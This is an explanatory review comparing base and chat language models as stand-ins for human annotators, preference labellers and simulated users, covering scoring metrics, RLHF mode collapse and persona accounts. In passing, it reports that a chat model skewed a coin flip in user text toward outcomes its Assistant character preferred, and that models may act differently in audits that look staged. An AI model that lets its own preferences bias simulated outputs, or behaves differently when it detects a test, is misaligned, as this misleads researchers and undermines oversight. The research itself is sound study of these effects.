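# Base models versus chat models as stand-ins for human raters

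## What a stand-in rater does and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever document it receives. They then post-train the base model to produce a chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions in products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

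AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends on large amounts of human judgement. People label harmful text, choose the better of two replies and hold test conversations with new models. Because human work is slow and expensive, researchers often use a language model as a stand-in. This is usually a chat model instructed to play a certain kind of person. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this default is a mistake because people disagree with one another and post-training removes much of that variety, while a base model keeps more of what it learned from its many human authors. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found that base models were better at simulating answers one person at a time, while chat models were mostly better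 at stating percentages for a whole population. The choice of model therefore depends on the task and how it is scored.

### The jobs that models take over

An annotator reads an item, such as a comment or a chatbot's reply, and labels it, for example as abusive or unsafe, or with a grade from one to five. Researchers use the labels to train and evaluate models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical test of whether a model can replace one annotator. The test draws panels of three human labels per item, swaps one label for the model's, and checks whether disagreement within the panels grows by more than a set margin (10% by default). Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the model passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The result depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed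 on the datasets about persuasion, loneliness and hate speech.

A preference labeller sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, whose scores for new replies guide the assistant's training. Labelling errors matter more than errors in a one-off evaluation, because the next model learns from them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes how alignment pipelines increasingly replace or supplement human preference labels with a model's labels, as Constitutional AI does.

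The remaining job is to play the user in a conversation. Petri, an open-source testing tool from the AI developer Anthropic, uses an automated agent to probe a model through long conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Simulated users also help to train assistants, and developers mostly rely on role-playing models there too, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), although several studies have found that chat models simulate users who are too predictable, cooperative and tidy.

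Much of the evidence on stand-in raters comes from a related task, answering opinion polls. Pollsters publish how thousands of people answered each question, which gives researchers a reliable baseline for judging a model. Annotation projects, by contrast, seldom collect more than a handful of labels per item.

### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, the model reads text and adjusts its parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) writes the objective as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the training text, a quantity also used below as a score. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a "document generator", which also reproduces the documents' biases. A base model has no particular tendency to be helpful, and if the text so far looks like an interview, it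 continues the interview.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. This teaches the model to follow instructions and keep to a format, but good answers take a lot of work to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct example. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

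Preference training uses those comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r to the labellers' choices. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

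The chat model is then trained to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same assumption and comparisons but does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers uses a program instead of human judgment to check the model's answers. The model attempts problems the program can check, such as math problems with known answers, and receives a reward when it answers correctly.

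Real pipelines combine these stages. Olmo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI published everything, including the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), then two shorter phases on more selective data and on long documents, then supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the chat version shares an early round of fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning with the "thinking" version because this improved the chat version's mathematics and code. Many developers now add synthetic training data generated from a written specification of how the assistant should behave, though according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026) human feedback still plays a central part.

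### Three targets

A stand-in can be used to predict the majority label, to predict the full response distribution (the share of people who give each possible answer), or to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it.

The majority label is enough for most annotation. Omar and colleagues point out that training or grading a model normally takes one label per item, so the signal that annotators share is what matters and their individual differences are noise. Other studies investigate the disagreement itself, and a stand-in that removes it removes the data they need.

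A model can track a whole pool of raters well and still misrepresent a minority within it. Omar and colleagues applied their test to DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings from people of known age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool. When the 13 demographic groups were tested separately, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three models failed among Latinx raters.

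The formula above shows that the distribution of human choices matters in preference labelling too, not just the majority choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer y₁. The reward gap that reproduces this share is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A stand-in that picks y₁ 98% of the time implies a gap of ln(0.98/0.02), about 3.9. It ranks the answers correctly, but a reward model trained on its labels will greatly overstate how strongly people prefer y₁.

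Writing human-like text is a separate skill from predicting how opinions are distributed. A model could state the exact percentages of a national poll but be unable to write one sentence that passes for a respondent's, while another could write convincing respondents who all hold the same opinion. Human-like text is often what matters for simulated users, since a model under test may act differently in a conversation that looks staged. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily one can tell Petri's coding audits from real use. The audits' "realism win rate" averaged 4.6%, and rose to 32.8% once the auditing model had real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

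### Getting a distribution out of a model

One run of a model produces one answer, so anyone who wants a distribution has to choose a way of extracting it.

Token-probability reading gets the whole distribution of answers from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. The researcher shows the model a question with lettered options and records the probability it gives to "A", "B" and so on as the next token. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, also use this method for names, adding up the probabilities of every fragment that could begin the same answer, such as "Don" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. One known fault is that models favour certain letters or positions regardless of content. Another is that a chat model may start with "My answer is", so its first token doesn't contain the answer.

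Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues collected 100 free-text answers per question without showing the model any options, which removes the position problem, and had another model sort the answers into the survey's categories. The sorting adds its own error, since the sorting model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 checked cases. A variant that takes less compute asks for 30 letters in a single response, each standing for one respondent. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tried this in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* and calculated that the small number of draws alone produces about a third as much error as guessing an even split.

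The last option is to ask the model to state the distribution of people's answers, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". The model then makes a claim about people instead of simulating one.

These methods can give different results for the same model. Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads were far from the stated bias, while the 30-letter sequences and the stated percentages came much closer. In 32 million simulated answers from chat models, Ahnert and colleagues found that the best method also depends on the target. Forcing a choice among the valid options best predicted individual voters' answers, while stated percentages were the most consistently close to the distribution of answers within groups.

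Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish emulation from estimation. In emulation, the model produces one simulated person's response at a time, and repeated sampling builds up the distribution. In estimation, the model states the whole distribution in one answer. Reading token probabilities belongs with emulation, since they are the odds from which the model would draw a single response. A random number generator can turn estimated percentages into individual labels, but these are only letters, without the text that a simulated user or interviewee has to supply.

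### Measuring the distance from people

The most common score is total variation distance (TVD). For a human distribution H and a model distribution M over the same answers,

TVD(H, M) = ½ × Σ |H(i) − M(i)|,

where the sum runs over all answers i. It is the share of responses that would have to move to another answer for the two distributions to match. Zero means identical and 1 means no overlap.

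If people split 50/30/20 on a question with three answers and stand-in A splits 40/35/25, A is off by 10, 5 and 5 points. Half of that 20-point total gives a TVD of 0.10. Stand-in B splits 98/2/0, so it is off by 48, 28 and 20 points and has a TVD of 0.48. Guessing one third for each answer requires no knowledge of people and gives a TVD of 0.167. B's TVD is almost three times as high, even though B correctly identifies the most common answer.

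| | Answers 1 / 2 / 3 | TVD | Wasserstein | Entropy (bits) | Negative log-likelihood (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Stand-in A | 40 / 35 / 25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Stand-in B | 98 / 2 / 0 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.14 | infinite |
| Even guess | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.167 | 0.30 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Real surveys show the same pattern. On the questions that Meister and colleagues assembled, putting all the weight on the true majority answer gave an average TVD of about 0.71, against 0.36 for an even guess. That is why many studies report results relative to the even guess. SimBench, a benchmark of 20 behavioural and survey datasets by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), rescales TVD so that a perfect match scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. On the single question above, A would score 40 and B −188. (The benchmark itself divides by an average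 over each dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would otherwise mean dividing by zero.)

Scoring by agreement between raters rewards the opposite behaviour. Two people drawn at random from the 50/30/20 population give the same answer 38% of the time. B matches a random person 49.6% of the time and A only 35.5%. B therefore scores higher on raw agreement than a second human would, and a stand-in loses this advantage as it copies the spread of human answers more closely. The results of Omar and colleagues on real data fit this pattern. In 49 of the 71 passing cases under the default prompt, the model raised the panel's agreement above the human level. Higher agreement is useful when the goal is a clean label. For studies of disagreement, they propose a stricter version of the test, which also fails a model that makes the panel too consistent.

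TVD ignores the order of the answers. If they run from "agree" to "disagree", moving ten points from the first answer to the second is a smaller mistake than moving them to the third, yet TVD is 0.10 either way. Wasserstein distance counts how far the responses have to travel, in steps along the scale:

W(H, M) = Σ |(H(1) + … + H(i)) − (M(1) + … + M(i))|,

with i running from the first answer to the last but one. It gives 0.10 for the short move and 0.20 for the long one. Ahnert and colleagues accordingly use TVD for votes, which have no natural order, and Wasserstein distance for scales of agreement.

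Entropy is calculated from a single distribution as −Σ H(i) log H(i), in bits when the logarithm has base 2. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers split evenly. Dividing by the maximum, here 1.58 bits, normalises it to between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues use this normalised figure to sort questions by how much people disagree. The people in the example score 0.94 and stand-in B scores 0.09. B's low score shows that it nearly always gives the same answer, but entropy doesn't measure accuracy, because a stand-in at 20/30/50 has the same entropy as the people even though their most and least common answers are swapped.

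Negative log-likelihood scores a model by the probability it gave to each human response. The penalty for a response is −log p, where p is that probability, so the penalty is large when p is small. The average penalty can't fall below the entropy of the human answers, which is 1.49 bits in the example, and A comes close to that. B gave the third answer zero probability, but a fifth of people chose it, so B's average penalty is infinite.

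The same measure works token by token on free text, where nobody can list all possible answers. Kang and colleagues compute it for the real user's next message in a conversation and compare it with the model's self-entropy, which is the same measure averaged over messages the model wrote itself. If the model had learned how users write, the two numbers would be close. They also use MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that sorts human and generated messages into clusters by meaning and compares how the two sets spread over the clusters. A model scores lower if it leaves out kinds of messages that people write or writes kinds that people rarely do.

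### Matched pairs and what they leave open

Comparing a base model with the chat model made from it holds size, design and pretraining data fixed, so differences in these are not mistaken for effects of post-training. Kang and colleagues use seven such matched pairs, Hu and colleagues use 13, and Grief-Albert and colleagues use three. Such pairs give the cleanest comparison available, though several other things still change along with post-training.

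Part of any gap between base and chat models may come from how researchers prompt them, sample their answers and sort the results. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so researchers write a document for it to continue. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave base models an interview transcript that breaks off where the participant is about to speak, with a demographic trait included as an earlier answer ("I am a Democrat"). They instructed the chat models to simulate a survey participant with that trait. To encourage variety, they also ran the chat models at a raised temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before each draw. The model used to sort answers into categories could not place between 13% and 21% of the base models' answers, depending on the model, and those answers were left out of the comparison.

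The elicitation method can differ too. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but asked chat models for stated percentages, reasoning that each type should use the method that suits it. That is reasonable, and their scores show what each model can do under good conditions, but they don't isolate the effect of post-training because the method changes along with the model type. Ahnert and colleagues showed how much the method can affect scores by varying it on chat models alone. On a German election survey from 2017, switching from first-token probabilities to a forced choice raised the accuracy score for individual voters by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

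Some base models have already been trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included it, along with reasoning traces, in the middle phase of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for later stages. Comparing such a base model with its chat version probably understates the full effect of assistant-style training. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open at which stage the variety disappears. Answering that requires intermediate versions of the model, which Olmo 3 provides but most model families do not.

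Some chat models have no published base model. Qwen 3 32B came out without one, and the developers of the strongest assistants keep theirs private. The three pairs in *Emulate or Estimate?* have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and outside researchers cannot currently check whether the gap between base and chat models grows or closes in the largest systems.

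## Why post-training is expected to narrow a model's answers

The case for base models depends on what each stage of training optimises. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text in its corpus. Preference training and reinforcement learning reward it for producing text that scores well, which it can do by giving the same answer every time.

### What pretraining penalises

Pretraining minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the training text, also called cross-entropy. For a human distribution H and a model distribution M, it has two parts:

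cross-entropy = entropy(H) + KL(H ‖ M), where KL(H ‖ M) = Σ H(i) log(H(i) / M(i)).

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training cannot change the entropy of human text, so it can reduce the loss only by reducing the divergence. For the earlier 50/30/20 split, the divergence is 0.03 bits for the 40/35/25 stand-in and infinite for the 98/2/0 one. The loss is therefore very high for any model that leaves out something people say.

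The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(M ‖ H) averages over the model's answers instead of people's, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the sum. By this measure the 98/2/0 stand-in is only 0.87 bits away from the human split. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models minimises a divergence in this direction, while supervised training minimises one in the other direction.

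GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that loss of variety depends more on the target a model is trained to match than on the switch in direction. In pretraining the target is the corpus, and in reinforcement learning it is a distribution that the reward has reshaped. Textbooks call the first direction "mass covering" and the second "mode seeking", which holds for a model too simple to fit its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible model, however, can fit the target almost exactly, and then both directions lead to the same solution.

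### A base model as a mixture of authors

A corpus has many authors, and the next line of a document depends on who is writing it. Kang and colleagues express this as a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Here c is the text so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the author's unseen state, including beliefs, mood and goals. Drawing from the mixture amounts to picking a plausible author and then writing what that author would write.

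Suppose someone asks online whether a city should close its centre to cars, and the context makes the next commenter 60% likely to be a resident of the centre and 40% likely to be a commuter. If 90% of residents and 15% of commuters would say yes, the mixture gives a 54% + 6% = 60% chance of a yes. If an earlier line shows that this is a motoring forum and the commuters' share rises to 80%, the chance of a yes falls to 30%. The model can adjust to a different population because the context changes the weight on each type of author.

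The idea slightly predates ChatGPT. The pseudonymous writer janus set it out in *Simulators*, an essay that Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* dates to September 2022. The essay separates the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters in the text it produces. Training a network on prediction does not give it any one character's goals, and it will just as readily continue the text of someone who wants the opposite. Developers can also train it to predict inconsistent or irrational behaviour, using only examples of that behaviour. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the related argument that a language model can infer properties of the agent likely to have written a text, and that these inferences shape what the model writes.

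A short persona leaves most of z unspecified. Two runs that begin with the same age and party may produce very different people, and Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because many different people fit the description. Anyone who needs one simulated person to answer a series of questions has to add each newly revealed trait to the context or begin with a long life story. Kang and colleagues argue that in a chat model, the personality part of z no longer depends much on the context, because post-training is meant to produce a consistent voice.

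### How a reward tilts the distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a distribution π₀ and looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues show what the best solution looks like. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

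J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Dividing π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) by its sum Z turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective then becomes

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z.

Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that π equals

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same solution.

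With two possible answers, post-training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. The table assumes a model that starts with a 60/40 split between the answers and a reward 1 point higher for one than the other.

| β | Higher reward for the majority answer | Higher reward for the minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 / 35 | 55 / 45 |
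| 1 | 80 / 20 | 36 / 64 |
| 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.4 | 1 / 99 |

A higher sampling temperature can undo some of this narrowing, and a value of about 3.5 would turn the 80/20 split back into 60/40. But the right temperature depends on the reward gap, which differs from question to question, and in free text the same setting would apply to every word and soon produce nonsense. When the reward favours the minority answer, that answer can become the more likely one, which happens in this example once β falls below about 2.5. Temperature cannot reverse this because it never changes which answer is more likely.

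Korbak and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula but draw different conclusions. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They credit the penalty with keeping the model fluent and varied. GX-Chen and colleagues in effect argue that the penalty is usually too weak to keep answers varied. If two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by only 0.1, a commonly used β of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The two groups disagree about how large reward gaps are relative to β, so the formula alone is not enough to predict how much a particular chat model's answers have narrowed.

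Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the mathematical result describes a limit, and that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at the same distance from the starting model. The starting model has usually been fine-tuned already, so it may have lost some of the base model's variety before reward training begins.

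Labellers judge how good a reply is, not whether they would have given it themselves, so the reward measures something different from what a survey measures. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that this pulls a model towards behaviour that people endorse and away from behaviour they actually show. Some respondents might give a rude or spiteful answer, but such an answer is unlikely to earn a high reward.

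### Preference collapse and proposed corrections

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a perfect reward model would not remove the distortion. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds of human preference. If the starting model splits 60/40 and people also prefer the first answer 60/40, the trained model splits 69/31. If the starting model splits 99/1 and 70% of people prefer the second answer, the trained model still gives the first answer 98% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model gives an answer virtually no chance, and the trained model almost never gives it even if people prefer it.

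In many pairs of replies sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model gave one reply nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this imbalance. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long reply is usually far less likely than a short one. The result therefore applies more to whole replies than to surveys in which each answer is a single letter.

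The proposed correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The optimum is then exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), which reproduces the reward model's preferences and does not depend on the starting model. Applying this directly produced unnatural text, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model does not reliably reject them. A second version applies the bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. In the same Llama experiment, however, the entropy of the outputs fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the model's answers became less varied even though its preferences matched the reward model's more closely.

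GX-Chen and colleagues also consider answers with equal rewards, which are common when a program checks whether an answer is correct. Under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of these answers stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In nearly every run with the ordinary objective, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting ratio was extreme, this is more narrowing than the formula predicts at the optimum, so the training process itself probably causes some of it.

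To correct this, they adjust the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that the optimal model gives them equal probability. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and says a KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper's fix is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

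None of these methods is designed to reproduce how people answer. Suppose people split 60/40 between two answers that earn equal rewards, and the starting model has learned this split. All three corrections push the model towards 50/50, while the ordinary optimum leaves it at 60/40. An even split may be ideal for brainstorming or drug discovery, but a stand-in rater should match the human proportions. The entropy bonus would reproduce those proportions only if the reward gap reflected how many people would give each answer.

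### One assistant behind every persona

A rival account focuses less on the shape of the reward and more on which character is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shares the view that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and people who use a chat model mostly interact with this character. The paper also discusses the possibility that one character plays another. This suggests that a chat model asked to be a thousand different respondents may produce one assistant's impressions of a thousand people. Almost all of the weight in the mixture would then fall on a single author, whose guesses about other people would replace their own answers.

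Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three chat models. They had the models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each role. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to professional roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the models' default behaviour lay close to the professional end. When asked to play roles near that end, such as a lawyer, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI. Artificially shifting their activity away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on the role completely.

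These results only partly support the account, because chat models can move away from the Assistant character. Emotional conversations made them drift from it even when no one was trying to cause this. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. They also ran the chat version's role-play text through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same directions of variation. The base model therefore already distinguishes these characters, though this does not show that it would produce them in realistic proportions.

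Marks and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the Assistant can influence what other speakers say. They wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip that would decide the assistant's next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, the chat model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. This is worrying for anyone using a chat model to simulate users, because the Assistant's preferences should not affect a coin flip in the user's text.

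The experiment does not show which mechanism is responsible. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character, that the network itself may have acquired preferences, or that it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. They also find that chat models often behave much like base models when the text doesn't look like a chat. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

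The two accounts can both be true, since a reward can shift the model's weight towards authors who write like a good assistant. But they lead to different predictions about personas. Suppose a base model says yes 60% of the time as a Democrat and 30% of the time as a Republican. If saying yes adds one point of reward for either persona, then at β = 1 the shares become 80% and 54%. The odds of a yes grow by the same factor for both personas, so the Democrat's odds remain 3.5 times the Republican's. An assistant playing both parts could shrink that ratio by giving its own opinion each time, or enlarge it by exaggerating party differences. A fair test would need the actual reward scores, because a reward model may also score how well an answer suits the persona.

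Steering a chat model away from the Assistant would be another test of the character account. The account would gain support if steering restored a realistic spread of survey answers without retraining. More random answers would not be enough, because behavioural experiments suggest that lost randomness is only part of the difference between base and chat models. Narrowing after supervised fine-tuning alone, which some laboratory tests have found, would also support the account, because that stage uses no reward.

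### Whose text a base model learns

The argument for base models rests on the assumption that the corpus represents the people a researcher wants to simulate. Kang and colleagues state explicitly that the model approaches the distribution of human utterances if the corpus is representative, the data plentiful and the training complete. Web text is far from a random sample. People who write a great deal contribute more of it than people who never post, and a novelist can write the words of a hundred invented characters. Even a perfect base model would learn what text tends to come next in certain kinds of documents, which may differ from what a panel of hired annotators or a national electorate would say.

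The right context can correct some of this by changing how much weight each author gets, as the motoring forum did. But context can only draw on what the model has learned about a group, and the model may inaccurately represent a group that writes little online or appears mostly in other people's descriptions. It may also be inaccurate on rarely discussed topics, because cross-entropy averages over the whole corpus and errors on those topics barely affect the total loss.

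Post-training replaces this bias with another. Korbak and colleagues point out that most RLHF studies recruited labellers from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia. A chat model may therefore differ from its base model in ways that reflect the tastes of a fairly small group of workers and the instructions they received.

Recent corpora also contain text written by chatbots. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes how this can feed back into training. For example, a chatbot finds a good way to explain a formula, people repeat the explanation in papers and blog posts, and the next model learns it from there. The paper argues for this mechanism but does not measure how much such text exists. Marks and colleagues report that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants adopt. Anthropic has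 also deliberately trained models on generated stories about well-behaved AI systems, in a separate phase before post-training.

Chatbots are additional authors in the mixture. If they receive 10% of the weight and always give the majority answer, a human split of 60/40 becomes 64/36. Their weight should be higher when the prompt is a polite question followed by space for a neat answer than when it is a transcript of two strangers arguing, because the first looks much more like a chatbot's document. The coin-flip test gives some reason to think the problem is still limited, since the base model behind a 2025 assistant showed little sign of the assistant's preferences. But the test covered only a narrow choice between tasks, and a base model could pass it and still answer opinion questions more like a chatbot than a person.

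## Laboratory tests of sampling and diversity

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the distribution that a model should reproduce, so they know the right answer exactly and need no survey data. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran such tests on matched pairs and on the intermediate versions of one model. Other researchers have measured how much models' outputs vary when they write stories, match words with colours or play games. Most of these studies find less variety in chat models, but few compare their results with human answers.

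### Drawing from a known distribution

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, for one answer per call and repeated each request 200 times at a temperature of 1. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The instruction evidently affected its answers, but it always gave the likelier one. When told to choose 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 every time.

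GPT-4o did little better without a specific target. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. It returned 7 in 97% of calls when asked for an integer from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin. When 42 was forbidden, its most common answer became 37, which made up 52% of the answers. Other chat models differed widely from one another on the 1-to-100 request. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time.

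Raising the temperature cannot fix this. For the 70/30 request, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers was 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Sampling divides that gap by the temperature, so restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

To test whether post-training is responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three matched pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used five target distributions: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a distribution with peaks at both ends (40/10/0/10/40) and a lopsided one (50/20/10/10/10). The last two rows of the table give the scores of two simple rules on the same targets.

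| | Mean TVD, base model | Mean TVD, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| *Rule: split answers evenly* | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| *Rule: always give the likeliest answer* | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The chat model had the larger average error in every family, and Qwen's did as badly as a rule that always gives the most likely answer. But the base models did no better on average than a rule that splits its answers evenly whatever the target. They beat the even split on the 70/30 choice, with errors between 0.03 and 0.15 against 0.20, although Llama's chat model did better there than its base model (0.02 against 0.15). On both uneven five-answer targets, all three base models had errors of 0.30 or more, well above the 0.20 that Jang and colleagues count as a failure. So the base models' advantage comes mostly from varying their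 answers and only partly from matching the right proportions.

### Which training is responsible

The differences within the matched pairs could come from the prompts, because the base models saw three worked examples before each request and the chat models saw none. Jang and colleagues ran three further tests to narrow down the cause.

The first used OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, whose developers also released its intermediate versions. The mean error rose at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so these increases don't measure how much error each stage would cause on its own.

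The second test checked whether any additional training would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the Qwen2.5 base model and continues pretraining on trillions more tokens, with no instructions to follow. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 and far below the chat model's 0.540, so more training does not by itself damage sampling.

The third test changed the model's parameters gradually. If θ_base and θ_tuned are the parameters before and after tuning, then

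θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

gives the base model at α = 0, the tuned model at α = 1, and an exaggerated version of the tuning at α = 1.25. Every version received the same prompt, with the three worked examples. On OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, the error was 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410 at these three settings. On Qwen2.5's full post-training it was 0.198, 0.459 and 0.519. This closes most of the loophole, because the gap appears even when the prompt stays the same. The chat format may still add something, since Qwen's chat model had an error of 0.540 when prompted in its usual way.

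According to Jang and colleagues, public descriptions of Mistral's chat model mention supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, yet its gap of 0.26 is larger than Llama's 0.15. If Mistral never trained on a reward, a reward that multiplies the odds of high-scoring answers cannot explain its narrowing. OLMo-2 gives firmer evidence that narrowing can occur without a reward, because its training stages are public and its error had already risen after supervised fine-tuning. That stage minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on a much narrower collection of text, in which a prompt usually comes with one polished answer. A model that matches this text closely will give less varied answers. The result also fits the account in which one assistant character answers for everyone. Reward and preference training still matter, since DPO added about as much error in OLMo-2 as supervised fine-tuning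 did.

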